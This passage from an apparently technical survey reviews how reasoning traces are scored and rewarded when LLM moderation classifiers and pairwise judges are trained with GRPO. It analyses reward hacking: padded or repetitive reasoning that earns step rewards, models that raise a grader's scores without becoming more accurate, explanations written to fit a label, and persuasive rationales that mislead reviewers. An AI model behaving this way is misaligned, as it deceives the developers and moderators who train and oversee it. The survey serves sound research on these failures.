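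Reasoning also seems more likely to help when the policy is new to the model. If the forum keeps one policy for years, training on labels may teach the classifier to apply it in a single pass. A classifier that receives a different policy with each request has to interpret the policy before applying it.

### Models that choose when to reason

If only some posts need reasoning, a model could learn to skip it on the others. *Think or Not?* (2025) reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-3B on AITZ, a test of operating phone apps. The model's answers were correct with or without thinking in 52.1% of cases, and correct only without thinking in another 14.5%. When told to skip the thinking on easy questions, the model still wrote full reasoning traces.

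GRPO alone has trouble fixing this, because it can favour a direct answer only if some rollouts answer directly. *Think or Not?* therefore adds a supervised fine-tuning stage that replaces randomly chosen reasoning traces with empty ones. After that, the model produces both kinds of rollout, and GRPO with outcome rewards can favour whichever works better. The method shortened responses by up to 90%.

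In the adaptive experiment by Li and colleagues, models settled into either always thinking or never thinking, depending on their ability, so they were not separating hard inputs from easy ones. They still matched or beat versions that the researchers had fixed in one mode.

*AdaGuard* (2026) applies selective reasoning to moderation. The model receives a text and a set of policies, which can change with each request, and gives a separate verdict on each policy. It can reason about all of the policies, none of them, or only those it predicts will be difficult. For the aimbot post, it might reason about the rule on offers but clear the post under the rules on nudity and spoilers without reasoning. The paper reports that selective reasoning matches the accuracy of full reasoning, even though the model reasons about far fewer policies.

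A developer who grades the reasoning of such a model has to decide how to reward a rollout with no reasoning. If good reasoning earns a bonus and a direct answer earns none, the model will learn to reason about every policy, including the easy ones. If a direct answer earns the full bonus, the model can avoid the grader by never reasoning.

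## How reasoning is scored and combined with the label reward

A developer who rewards reasoning has to score each trace, then decide how to combine that score with the reward for a correct label. The score can come from comparing the trace with reasons that people gave, from a language model's grade, from checks on the facts the trace states, or from how much each step raises the probability of the correct label. These scores measure different things, and a model can raise any of them without reasoning better.

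### Matching the reasons people gave

Suppose a moderator gives three reasons for removing the aimbot post: it concerns cheating software, it names a price, and it invites buyers to get in touch. A trace that states two of these reasons would score two-thirds. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team and not the group behind *PRIME*, use a score of this kind to train generative judges, models that write out their reasons before choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5 splits each annotator's explanation into separate reasons, and another language model matches them with the judge's reasons.

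Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason. Otherwise a broad statement such as "this post advertises something banned" could earn credit for all three. The training score also favours putting the matching reasons first:

(Σ_k P@k · I(k)) / |R_h|

Here I(k) is 1 if the k-th reason matches and 0 if not, P@k is the share of the first k reasons that match, and |R_h| is the number of human reasons. If the first and third of a judge's reasons match, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 3, or 0.56. If the second and third match, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 3, or 0.39.

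Under this formula, an unmatched reason at the end of the list doesn't lower the score. A model can therefore keep adding reasons to increase its chance of another match, and Wang and colleagues cap the length of the list only in testing. The score also credits only reasons that match the moderator's, so a true and relevant reason that the moderator didn't write down adds nothing to it.

The method adds little work if annotators already explain their decisions, since they only have to write their reasons as a list. It still needs experts, whose time is scarce. Liu and colleagues report that going from a few hundred expert labels without reasons to a few thousand takes Meta several months and costs at least ten times as much.

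### Asking a language model to grade

With an LLM judge, people don't have to explain every example. In *Genesis* (2026), which trained models to answer questions about images, the judge scores a trace from 0 to 1 on whether its steps follow from the evidence, cover a reference solution and fit together. The total reward gives the most weight to the right answer, less to the judge's scores and the least to correct formatting. With the same data and computing budget, adding the judge's scores raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average on seven tests from 52.4 to 53.2. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may be noisy. *BLM-Guard* (2026) describes a similar mix of rewards for moderating adverts, with a critique guided by written principles.

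The judge has to evaluate every rollout, so 64 rollouts per post and three criteria require up to 192 grades for each post. The capacity of Meta's judge limited how many rollouts Liu and colleagues could sample.

Models can also learn to score higher without becoming much more accurate. *VeriGate* trained a small model on hard mathematics problems using only the scores of a process reward model. Those scores rose quickly, while the share of right answers stayed almost flat. The trained model's solutions received an average score of 0.51 from the grader used in training and 0.03 from an independent one. Wrong solutions that scored highly tended to be longer, with more steps and more stock phrases.

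Scoring each sentence separately also lets a model earn reward by padding its reasoning. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), each sentence earned +1 if the supplied text supported it and −1 if not. The model began writing correct sentences that added nothing. For the aimbot post, it might write, "The post names a price. The price is twenty dollars. Twenty dollars is the price." The researchers added a penalty based on how similar each sentence is to the most similar earlier sentence.

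### Checking intermediate answers

Some tasks allow exact checks of the reasoning. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), the model writes its trace in a fixed structure, software extracts the claims, and rules or solvers check each one. The reasoning reward is a weighted average of the results, so training needs no LLM judge. Moderation has fewer such tools, and Liu and colleagues observe that it has no "safety compiler" to audit a trace the way a compiler checks code. Checks in moderation can still use moderators' recorded answers to simple questions, such as whether a post names a price.

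*TaxonRL* (von Klinski and Schall, 2026) is the clearest test of this approach in classification. The model decides whether two bird photographs show the same species. Before answering, it names the order, family and genus of each bird, and can stop at the first rank where the birds differ. For a bee-eater and a kingfisher, it writes that both belong to the order Coraciiformes but to different families, Meropidae and Alcedinidae. The names come from a biodiversity database, so they require no extra labeling once someone has identified the species.

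The reward for a rollout is

r = 0.4 · format + 0.3 · label + 0.3 · attributes

The format term is 1 if the output has the required structure. The attribute term is the share of intermediate answers that are right. The label term is y · log ŷ + (1 − y) · log(1 − ŷ), where y is 1 if the species are the same and ŷ is the probability that the model states. (The paper prints this with the opposite sign, which would reward errors, but its wording describes the version here.)

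The weights poorly reflect how much each term affects training. Points that every rollout earns cancel out in GRPO, and the untrained model already followed the format 99.3% of the time, so the format term had almost no effect despite having the largest weight. The label and attribute terms have equal weights but different ranges. A model that is 90% sure of its label scores −0.11 on the label term if it is right and −2.30 if it is wrong, a gap of 0.66 after weighting. The attributes can change the reward by at most 0.30.

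The table shows accuracy on the three hardest kinds of pair and on the whole test set. All the versions trained with GRPO got all the remaining pairs right.

| Training | Lookalikes from distant groups | Same species | Same genus, different species | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 86.8% | 41.5% | 70.9% |
| Imitation of written reasoning | 52.9% | 85.7% | 43.8% | 72.8% |
| Label-only GRPO | 72.1% | 83.7% | 89.6% | 89.8% |
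| GRPO, "same" or "different" at each rank | 77.9% | 83.7% | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| GRPO, named ranks | 79.4% | 83.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

People scored 77.3% on the same task. Label-only GRPO produced most of the improvement, and the intermediate rewards added 1.9 points. On a test set of about 475 pairs, that is roughly nine more correct answers, which could be due to chance. Rewarding only "same" or "different" at each rank kept two-thirds of the gain. Von Klinski and Schall suggest that naming a family makes the model attend to the features that define it. A name is also much harder to guess than one of two options, which matters for moderation, where most intermediate questions would have yes-or-no answers.

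The gains were larger when the task was to recognise individual animals. Accuracy rose from 71.2% to 78.2% for gorillas, with each animal's age and sex class as the intermediate answer, and from 78.6% to 87.4% for chimpanzees, with age group as the intermediate answer. For sea stars it rose from 93.9% to 95.6%. The gain for fungi is unclear because the paper's text gives 4.0 points and its table gives 6.4. In the table, accuracy on same-species pairs rose from 77.4% to 91.2% but fell slightly on every other kind of pair, so part of the gain may come from the model answering "same" more often.

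Rewarding the ranks also lengthened the traces from 121 tokens to 319. Length alone doesn't explain the higher accuracy, since the model trained by imitation wrote traces of 351 tokens and was far less accurate.

The final model named the right order in 97.9% of test pairs, the right family in 90.1% and the right genus in 86.9%. These figures slightly overstate its accuracy, because a model that rightly stops at the family level gets credit for the genus too. On same-species pairs, the model gave the right answer 88.2% of the time but the right genus only 74.2%, so for at least 14% of those pairs it was right despite naming the wrong genus. Von Klinski and Schall argue that accurate intermediate answers show that the reasoning causes the decision, but the accuracy might equally reflect clear photographs, which make both the genus and the species easier to recognise.

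Their method needs a fixed list of intermediate questions, and they tested it on one base model. A forum could write such a list for its rule on cheating software, but moderators would have to answer every question for every training post.

### Measuring how far each step moves the label

A step can also earn credit for making the right label more likely, as in the advantage rewards of Jia and colleagues. *PRInTS* (2025) estimates this credit by sampling completions before and after each step. Sampling 16 completions after each of five steps would add 80 completions per trace. *P2S* (2026) describes a related method that rewards a step for making the next part of a verified reference solution more likely.

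A cheaper way is to stop the trace after each step and read off the probability of the right answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this in a method called SWAP, which aims to shorten traces without losing accuracy. After step k, they compute

ℓ_k = (1/|a*|) · log P(a* | x, s_1, …, s_k)

where a* is the right answer, |a*| is its length in tokens and s_1 to s_k are the steps so far. The step's progress reward is

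Δ_k = max(0, ℓ_k − max_{j<k} ℓ_j)

so a step earns something only if it takes the model beyond its previous best. Without that condition, a model could collect credit repeatedly by raising a doubt and then resolving it.

If a trace is longer than the median correct rollout for the same problem, SWAP also subtracts a length penalty. The total penalty is P = λ · (L − L_target) / L_target, where L is the trace's length and L_target is the median. Each step takes a share w_k of the penalty, proportional to exp(−(ℓ_k − ℓ_{k−1})/τ), so unhelpful steps lose more. The step's reward is Δ_k − P · w_k.

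Suppose the probability of "violates" is 60% before any reasoning and the trace is 50% too long. With λ and τ both equal to 1, the rewards are as follows.

| Step | Probability of "violates" afterwards | Progress reward | Length penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A price and an invitation make this an offer | 90% | 0.41 | 0.13 | +0.28 |
| Some members do joke about cheating | 80% | 0 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
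| The policy bans offers | 95% | 0.05 | 0.16 | −0.11 |

The last step loses points even though it states the rule that decides the case, because the model's confidence was already very high. The score measures how much a step changes the model's confidence, which may have little to do with how much a reader needs that step. A model could also earn nearly all the credit by writing "this post violates the policy" in its first sentence.

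SWAP adds the normalised step rewards, weighted by 0.3, to the usual label advantage, but only in rollouts with the right answer. On five mathematics tests, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 47.7% to 53.4% and cut the average trace from 9,775 tokens to 3,486. Spreading the penalty evenly over the steps also gave 53.4%, with 4,676 tokens, so weighting the penalty by each step's importance shortened the traces but did not improve accuracy. Training on the step rewards alone gave 45.4%, below the 47.7% the model scored before training.

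The results also depend on how the reasoning is divided into steps. Li and colleagues used steps of about 350 tokens. With 150-token steps, accuracy on one test fell from 86.5% to 83.6%. An average *TaxonRL* trace and many moderation traces would fit inside a single 350-token step, so a classifier would need a different division.

Some methods reward certainty without checking which label the model is becoming certain of. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives a two-label example of how this can go wrong. The model starts at 50% for each label, and its first step moves the probability of the right label to 90% or 10%, with equal chance. The model becomes more certain either way, but the log-probability of the right label falls by about 0.51 on average (½ · log(0.9/0.5) + ½ · log(0.1/0.5) ≈ −0.51).

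### Adding or multiplying

Rewarding the reasoning alone is rarely safe. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only matching reasons, their model began giving verdicts that contradicted its reasoning. Developers therefore combine the reasoning score with the label reward, usually by averaging or multiplying. Meta's moderation team averages four scores with equal weights, and the Qwen team multiplies its rationale score by the label reward. *PRIME* also multiplies two yes-or-no scores, which makes its reward all-or-nothing.

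Take a new group of four rollouts, in which a rationale scores 0.75 if it passes three of four checks.

| Rollout | Label | Rationale score | Average | Advantage | Product | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right (1) | 0.75 | 0.875 | +1.4 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| B | right (1) | 0 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | wrong (0) | 0.75 | 0.375 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | wrong (0) | 0 | 0 | −1.4 | 0 | −0.58 |

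With a label-only reward, the lucky guess in B would have an advantage of +1. Averaging reduces this to +0.2, so training still mildly encourages it. Changing the weights does not solve this. If the label counts for less than about 43% of the total, B's advantage becomes negative, but C's becomes positive by the same amount, so training encourages a rollout with the wrong label.

Multiplying discourages a lucky guess as strongly as it does a wrong label with worthless reasoning. It also gives C and D the same reward, although C's reasoning was mostly good. A bigger weakness is that when all four rationales score zero, every product and therefore every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the post even though two of its labels were right. Averaging would give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as a label-only reward. Multiplying therefore requires a model that already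 writes some acceptable rationales, which is one reason to begin with supervised fine-tuning.

Both rules behave alike on easy posts, where every rollout has the right label and only the rationale scores differ. Suppose three rationales score 0.75 and the fourth scores 0.70 because the judge was slightly inconsistent. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives the first three rollouts advantages of +0.58 and the fourth −1.73, so the update comes entirely from noise in the judge's scores.

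Averaging also hides how much each reward contributed to a rollout's score. A rollout scores 0.5 if it has a right label with a worthless rationale or a wrong label with a perfect one. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO cannot distinguish two rollouts with equal weighted totals. *GDPO* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the better rollout gets the same advantage whether it beats the other on both rewards or only one.

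*GDPO* deals with this by normalising each reward across the group before adding the rewards together. In the four-rollout example, the labels become +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the rationale scores become +1, −1, +1 and −1. Their averages are +1, 0, 0 and −1, so training reinforces neither the lucky guess nor the good rationale with the wrong label. Normalising corrects for the wider spread of the label scores, which gave them more influence in an equal-weight average.

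### Finding the step that went wrong

Rollout A failed one of its four checks, but averaging gives every token in it an advantage of +1.4, including those in the failed step. With GRPO, the model can still learn to fix that step, but only indirectly, by sampling other rollouts that get it right and score higher. This takes many rollouts, and it fails if the model makes the same mistake in all of them. *TaxonRL* has this limitation too. Its program can mark the genus wrong and the family right, but it then averages these results into one number for the whole trace.

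Giving each step its own advantage keeps that information. *FaithMed* (2026) trains models to answer medical questions by searching for evidence. A judge applies only the criteria relevant to each step, and the method then compares that step with others the model took after seeing similar evidence. This means it grades a search against other searches, which is fairer than comparing it with a final answer.

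*VeriGate* uses step scores from a process reward model only when every answer in a group is wrong and the answers therefore provide no signal. It uses ordinary GRPO for groups with both right and wrong answers, and leaves groups with only right answers alone. Each step gets credit for its own score and all later ones, as in *DeepSeekMath*, but the scores are added up before they are normalised. Suppose one wrong solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another has 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The sums are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for the first and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the second. After normalisation, the advantages are about +1.97, +0.45 and −0.90 for the first and −0.06, −0.56 and −0.90 for the second. The model learns to repeat the first solution's high-scoring opening steps even though they led to a wrong answer.

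The table shows a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over six mathematics tests, calculated from the paper's results.

| Use of step scores | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (label-only GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores, on every problem | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when every answer is wrong | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step, on every problem | 21.7% |
| Separate credit for each step, only when every answer is wrong | 27.8% |

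In the second and fourth rows, the step scores replaced the answer reward, and both versions did worse than label-only training. Restricting when the scores applied helped more than giving each step separate credit. Adding the answer reward to every step's score at a fixed weight did not consistently improve results. The gains are modest. About 70% of the advantage over label-only GRPO came from a single test, and a GRPO variant without step scores reached 26.6%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.0% to 43.6%.

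The paper proves that a stylistic trick does not change the advantages if it shifts or rescales all the sums for a problem equally, so the model gains nothing from it. The proof does not cover adding steps to a solution. A fourth step scoring 0.5 would add 0.5 to the sum for every earlier step in that solution, which could reward padding.

A two-label classifier would benefit less from this design. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in one training set, so the step scores applied often. If a classifier guessed at random between two labels, all eight rollouts would be wrong for only about one post in 256. The step scores would mostly apply to posts that the classifier consistently misjudges, where they might reinforce the most convincing arguments for the wrong label. In any group with both correct and incorrect labels, such as A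 to D, the method ignores the rationale scores and gives a lucky guess the full advantage of +1.

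## What happened in content moderation

In December 2025, Liu and colleagues published tests of several of these rewards on three of Meta's moderation tasks. They call the tasks Task 1, Task 2 and Task 3 and do not name the policies involved. Each task has two labels, violating and non-violating. In their sample prompt, the model receives an account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. It works through the policy step by step, then gives a true-or-false answer for each step and for the conclusion. The reward experiments used two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also reads images.

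### Explanations that shrank

When the reward depended on matching the final label, performance soon stopped improving, and the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Some contained almost nothing before "True" or "False". Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, although the reward did not require an explanation. Reasoning also shrank in the earlier experiments on text and image classification, where very short traces did not obviously reduce accuracy. The shorter explanations may therefore mean only that the model could label the posts without much text, but they are still a serious problem for a platform that wants to show them to someone.

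The shrinking also made the explanations look more truthful than they were. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and a separate hallucination detector to look for claims that the policy or the post did not support. The measured error rate fell during training, but shorter explanations contain fewer claims that could be wrong. If 10% of a model's claims are false, an explanation with ten claims has a 65% chance of containing at least one error, while an explanation with two claims has a 19% chance. Counting errors per claim would avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues concluded that the model had not become better grounded in the facts and was increasingly writing justifications to fit the label.

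The problems also depended on whether training began with supervised fine-tuning. With a few hundred examples, reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model often matched supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands. But the model became worse at following its instructions, which the paper calls "faithfulness". Starting with supervised fine-tuning kept the reasoning orderly but led to more factual errors, because the model wrote plausible arguments for the right label that misdescribed the policy.

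Moderation has no equivalent of a compiler to catch such errors, because someone has to interpret what counts as an offer under a policy, and experienced moderators may disagree. Liu and colleagues therefore settled for a rubric, a list of questions that a language model or a person can answer about the reasoning.

### Rewards for length and for meeting a rubric

Their full reward is

R = ¼ · accuracy + ¼ · format + ¼ · length + ¼ · rubric

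The accuracy term checks the final label, and the format term checks the structure of the output. The length term favours responses whose length falls within a target range. The rubric term scores whether the reasoning follows the instructions, agrees with the policy and applies the task's criteria correctly. The table gives F1 scores on Task 1, with the reported intervals in brackets.

| Reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
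|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| The same, plus length | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| The same, plus length and rubric | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The length reward did not improve Qwen3's F1, so rewarding longer text does not explain that model's improvement. For Qwen2.5-VL, the length reward produced slightly more than half of the total gain. Adding the rubric raised precision in both models, from 0.41 to 0.54 and from 0.45 to 0.54, so a larger share of the posts they flagged were real violations.

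The intervals overlap, so these gains are uncertain. If they are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, adding the rubric improved Qwen3 by about 1.6 standard errors and Qwen2.5-VL by about 0.9. Overlap does not rule out a real effect. Comparing the models post by post would be a more sensitive test, but the paper does not report one. The rubric score also kept rising after the accuracy reward levelled off. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of further learning, but training on any score tends to raise it.

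The baseline may also have been unusually weak. Elsewhere in the paper, Qwen3 8B reaches an F1 of 0.87 on Task 1 after GRPO on 677 examples, and 0.88 after GRPO on 61 examples where its sampled answers had disagreed. The paper does not explain why the same model scores 0.49 to 0.61 in the reward comparison. The 0.87 has a much narrower interval (0.86–0.89), so the test set may have been different. Ordinary training settings also had a large effect. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 1,024 raised the share of Task 1 violations caught at 90% precision from 18% to 81%. The rubric might therefore have helped a poorly tuned run without being much use in a well-tuned one.

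On Task 3, people supplied the rubric answers. Adding a reward based on these answers improved the area under the precision-recall curve, a summary of performance across all thresholds, by 4% over rewarding accuracy and format alone. Using human answers avoids the errors of an LLM judge, but it also gives the model more human supervision than the baseline had.

### Less extreme scores

Meta's reasoning models had the same near-certain scores that hurt recall in *Reasoning's Razor*. Averaging over several traces helped if the traces varied enough. Sampling temperature controls how random the output is, and Liu and colleagues got the best results between 0.7 and 1.0. At higher temperatures, the model made more formatting errors and other mistakes.

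In their other remedy, the model reasons, gives a first label, answers narrower questions such as whether the post contains a link, and then gives a final label. For the aimbot post, it might answer "violates", confirm that the post names a price and invites buyers, and answer "violates" again with a less extreme probability. On Task 3, this raised the share of violations caught at 90% precision from 5% to 59%, and the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.77 to 0.89.

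That change is far larger than any in the reward comparison, although the task and measure differ. The method also needs no grader for the reasoning. The published comparison does not separate the benefit of making a second decision from the benefit of asking narrower questions.

### Rewarding confidence in hateful-meme detection

In *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), training a model with ordinary GRPO to explain memes before labelling them worked no better than training it to label them directly. On the Hateful Memes benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an F1 of 74.5 with explanations and 75.0 without them. Explanations might help because an innocent picture and an innocent caption can be hateful together, and explaining the connection could help a model label the meme.

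They added a reward based on the model's confidence in its label after it had written an explanation. If x is the meme, e the explanation and d the label, they calculate the entropy

H(d | e, x) = −Σ_d P(d | e, x) · log P(d | e, x)

which is near zero when the model is almost certain. A right label earns a bonus of 0.2 if the entropy is 0.1 or less, and the bonus falls steadily to zero at 0.5. A wrong label loses 0.05 if the entropy is 0.1 or less. Above that, it earns a bonus that rises from zero to 0.2 at an entropy of 0.5. With two labels and natural logarithms, this gives the following values.

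| Probability of the chosen label | Entropy | Bonus if right | Bonus if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.06 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| 90% | 0.33 | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0 | +0.20 |

A correct label also earns the usual accuracy reward of 1, so the model cannot gain reward by choosing a wrong label and being unsure of it. The bonus requires no human explanations or judge, but it does not measure whether the explanation is true, so the explanation "this meme is hateful" could earn the full bonus if the label is correct.

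Mei and colleagues added their changes one at a time, so we can isolate the effect of the bonus. In the table, the judge's score measures how closely an explanation matches one written by a person.

| Training | F1, hateful or benign | F1, type of attack | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 74.5 | 61.2 | 5.2 |
| Policy manual added to the imitation stage | 75.8 | 70.8 | 5.6 |
| Detailed categories taught before the two-label task | 78.4 | 74.3 | 5.8 |
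| Confidence bonus added | 81.1 | 75.6 | 6.2 |

The bonus accounts for 2.7 of the 6.6 points gained on the two-label task and 1.3 of the 14.4 points gained on attack types. The rest came from teaching the policy and from the order of training. Changing the order also nearly doubled the average response length on the two-label task, from 28 tokens to 52, so longer outputs may have contributed. All four versions learned from labels for attack types and targets, which a platform with only "hateful" and "benign" labels would not have. After the full training, imitating human-written explanations in the first stage led to an F1 score of 79.2, compared with 81.1 for imitating detailed labels with the policy manual.

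People also rated the complete method's explanations as more helpful than those from ordinary GRPO, with an average of 2.2 out of 4 compared with 1.6. The share of explanations that supported the label rose from 96% to 100%. Because both comparisons test the complete method, they do not show how much the bonus contributed.

The complete method produced very confident predictions. Average entropy was 0.019 when the label was right and 0.048 when it was wrong. With two labels, an entropy of 0.048 means that one label has a probability of about 99%. Ordinary GRPO produced less confident predictions overall, but they were slightly more confident when wrong than when right. The complete method reversed that ordering and improved calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. A platform that sets a strict threshold would still need to check whether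 some false alarms now score as high as real violations.

### Rewarding the length of the thinking

In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on the same English benchmark and on Arabic memes that may contain propaganda. The model generates a chain of thought, then a label, then an explanation for the reader. The reward weights are 0.35 each for the format and the label, 0.12 for the explanation's overlap with a reference, 0.10 for a long enough chain of thought, and 0.08 for an explanation of about 100 words.

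The model writes the explanation after the label, so rewarding the explanation cannot affect the label in the same response. It could still help indirectly by changing what the model learns. The only reward aimed at the content of the thinking is for length, which the model could earn with filler.

Without the thinking-length reward, responses became shorter while the total reward rose, especially on the Arabic memes. Adding the length reward raised macro-F1 from 0.79 to 0.80 in English and from 0.577 to 0.597 in Arabic. English accuracy rose from 81.2% to 82.0%, a difference of 16 of the 2,000 test memes, and Arabic accuracy fell slightly. Kmainasi and colleagues trained each version once. Their significance tests compare the GRPO models with the imitation-trained models they started from, so the tests do not establish that the length reward helped. They did not train a version without the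 explanation-overlap reward, so its effect is unknown.

Extra supervision made a larger difference on the Arabic memes. Adding labels for 23 propaganda techniques to the imitation stage raised macro-F1 from 0.43 to 0.51, and adding reasoning traces from GPT-4.1 raised it to 0.54. Two language models proposed the technique labels and a third merged them, so the labels did not require many human annotations. The best reasoning model eventually reached a macro-F1 of 0.612 and an accuracy of 72.8%. A model trained only to output labels had a slightly lower macro-F1 (0.594) but a higher accuracy (76.6%).

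### A judge that sees the correct label

*BLM-Guard*, which moderates short video adverts for the Chinese company Kuaishou, also improved a great deal when a judge graded its reasoning. The model identifies the general problem, such as misleading marketing, and the specific violation, such as an exaggerated claim about income. The basic reward gives half a point for each one it gets right. The judge, a language model, then receives the correct labels and the moderation guidelines, chooses principles such as clear causal reasoning, weights them, and scores the reasoning 0, 0.5 or 1 on each.

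| Training | Both labels right | F1 for risky adverts | Consistency of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.3% | 0.867 | 0.776 |
| GRPO with the basic reward | 80.1% | 0.894 | 0.781 |
| GRPO with the judge added | 91.4% | 0.969 | 0.845 |

Some of the gain may come from the judge's access to the correct labels, which lets it give more detailed information about the label than the basic reward does. The judge's top score requires a sound conclusion as well as sound reasoning, so its grade partly repeats the label reward. Repetition alone would change little, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. But when every rollout has the wrong labels and gets the same basic reward, that reward gives no signal, while the judge can still favour the trace that came closest.

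The consistency score is also weak evidence of better reasoning, because a model based on GPT-4o assigned it using moderation principles much like those in the training reward. A trained model could learn to write traces that such a judge scores highly. Ratings from independent moderators who didn't know which model wrote each trace would be better evidence.

### Shorter reasoning without lower scores

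*GuardReasoner-Omni*, by contrast, rewards brevity. The model labels a user's request and a chatbot's reply as harmful or not, and each correct label adds 0.5 to the reward. If both labels are right, the reward falls with every token beyond a target length, up to a maximum penalty. If either is wrong, there is no length penalty, so training doesn't push the model to shorten its reasoning in those cases.

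| Training | 3B: requests | 3B: replies | 3B: tokens | 7B: requests | 7B: replies | 7B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 85.3 | 71.5 | 278 | 85.4 | 71.8 | 280 |
| GRPO without the penalty | 86.2 | 71.4 | 281 | 86.1 | 73.1 | 280 |
| GRPO with the penalty | 86.2 | 72.8 | 177 | 86.4 | 72.9 | 177 |

The penalty shortened the responses by more than a third, and the F1 scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. This is good evidence against the idea that moderation models always benefit from writing more. It does not show that Meta's collapsed explanations were adequate, because the shortened responses were still 177 tokens long, or roughly 130 words.

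GRPO without the penalty also left the length almost unchanged, unlike label-only training at Meta. Unlike Meta's model, *GuardReasoner-Omni* began by imitating traces for 181,000 examples. It also kept GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model, a penalty Meta had removed. Keeping that penalty probably doesn't explain the stable length on its own, because Kmainasi and colleagues kept it too and their responses still shrank.

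Two controls would make the other results easier to interpret. The first is to reward length without grading the content, as Meta did, and check that the final responses are equally long. The second is to give the label-only model the same extra information that the grader uses, for example by training it to predict the human answers to the rubric questions. If that closed the gap between the label-only model and the one trained with the grader, the developer would need better labels more than a judge of reasoning.

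### Effects on human reviewers

A platform might accept a small gain in accuracy, or none, if better rationales helped its moderators catch the model's mistakes. The most relevant experiment is by Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*. They asked 25 professional moderators at Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each. The moderators saw no explanation for a third of the posts, the policy rule the post had supposedly broken for another third, and highlighted phrases marked with their role, such as the target of the attack, for the remaining third.

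The highlights saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, which would come to about 370 hours over a million posts. The general policy rule saved no time. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, even for the 10% of posts that broke no rule, where the explanations were for a violation that had not occurred. Experienced moderators were apparently hard to mislead.

The explanations came from an edited dataset, and 80% of the posts had a correct one. The best model at the time scored only about 53% on producing such explanations. Fluent paragraphs from a language model may also affect people differently from a few highlighted words.

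*Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023) surveyed 2,400 people, who rated the explanations highly for fluency and logic. However, the persuasive explanations could lead to wrong judgments about whether a post was hateful. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) reports that models asked to defend a wrong answer can make it look right to both people and other language models, often by reframing the question and selecting details that support the answer. A moderation model that writes arguments to fit its label could mislead reviewers in the same way.

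Explanations can also help people notice mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested this with questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. When the AI was wrong, people found the right answer 47.5% of the time if they saw its explanation, compared with 27.5% if they saw only its answer. Explanations also raised agreement with the AI's correct answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. But even with explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. An LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument, while a moderator may have to know the policy, the slang and the history of a dispute.

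Visible flaws in an explanation can help a reviewer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. If process rewards from a judge make a classifier's rationales more coherent without making its labels more accurate, moderators may lose a clue that something is wrong. Mei and colleagues measured an improvement in coherence, but the labels improved too, so we can't tell from their result whether this happened.

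How a platform presents a model's reasoning may matter as much as how it trains the model. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 members of the public report illegal posts under German law. One group saw a single suggested legal category with a rationale, another saw arguments for and against several categories, and a third had no AI help. The researchers deliberately made some of the AI's advice wrong. In those cases, people who saw arguments for and against chose the right category more often than people who saw one recommendation, and their mistakes were legally closer to the right answer. The single rationale did not improve the reasons people wrote in their reports, and sometimes made them worse. Its advantage was that people worked faster when the AI was right.

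## What happened in models that judge pairs of answers

A model that picks the better of two answers is also a two-label classifier. It receives a question and two candidate answers, writes its reasons, and outputs "A" or "B". As in moderation, rewarding only the label therefore rewards many verdicts that rest on bad reasons.

Pairwise judging is a good task for testing rewards for reasoning because people have already written down many of their reasons for preferring one answer to another. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is a public dataset of over 40,000 comparisons between answers to general, scientific, programming and multilingual questions, and it includes the annotators' explanations of their preferences. Three studies from 2026 used this dataset to train judges with and without a reward for the judges' reasons.

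### How a judge's errors reach other models

Developers use judges to train chatbots. The judge compares the chatbot's answer to a question with another answer, and the chatbot earns a reward if the judge prefers its answer. A moderation model that mislabels a post has made one mistake, but a chatbot can learn to exploit a mistake that its judge makes consistently.

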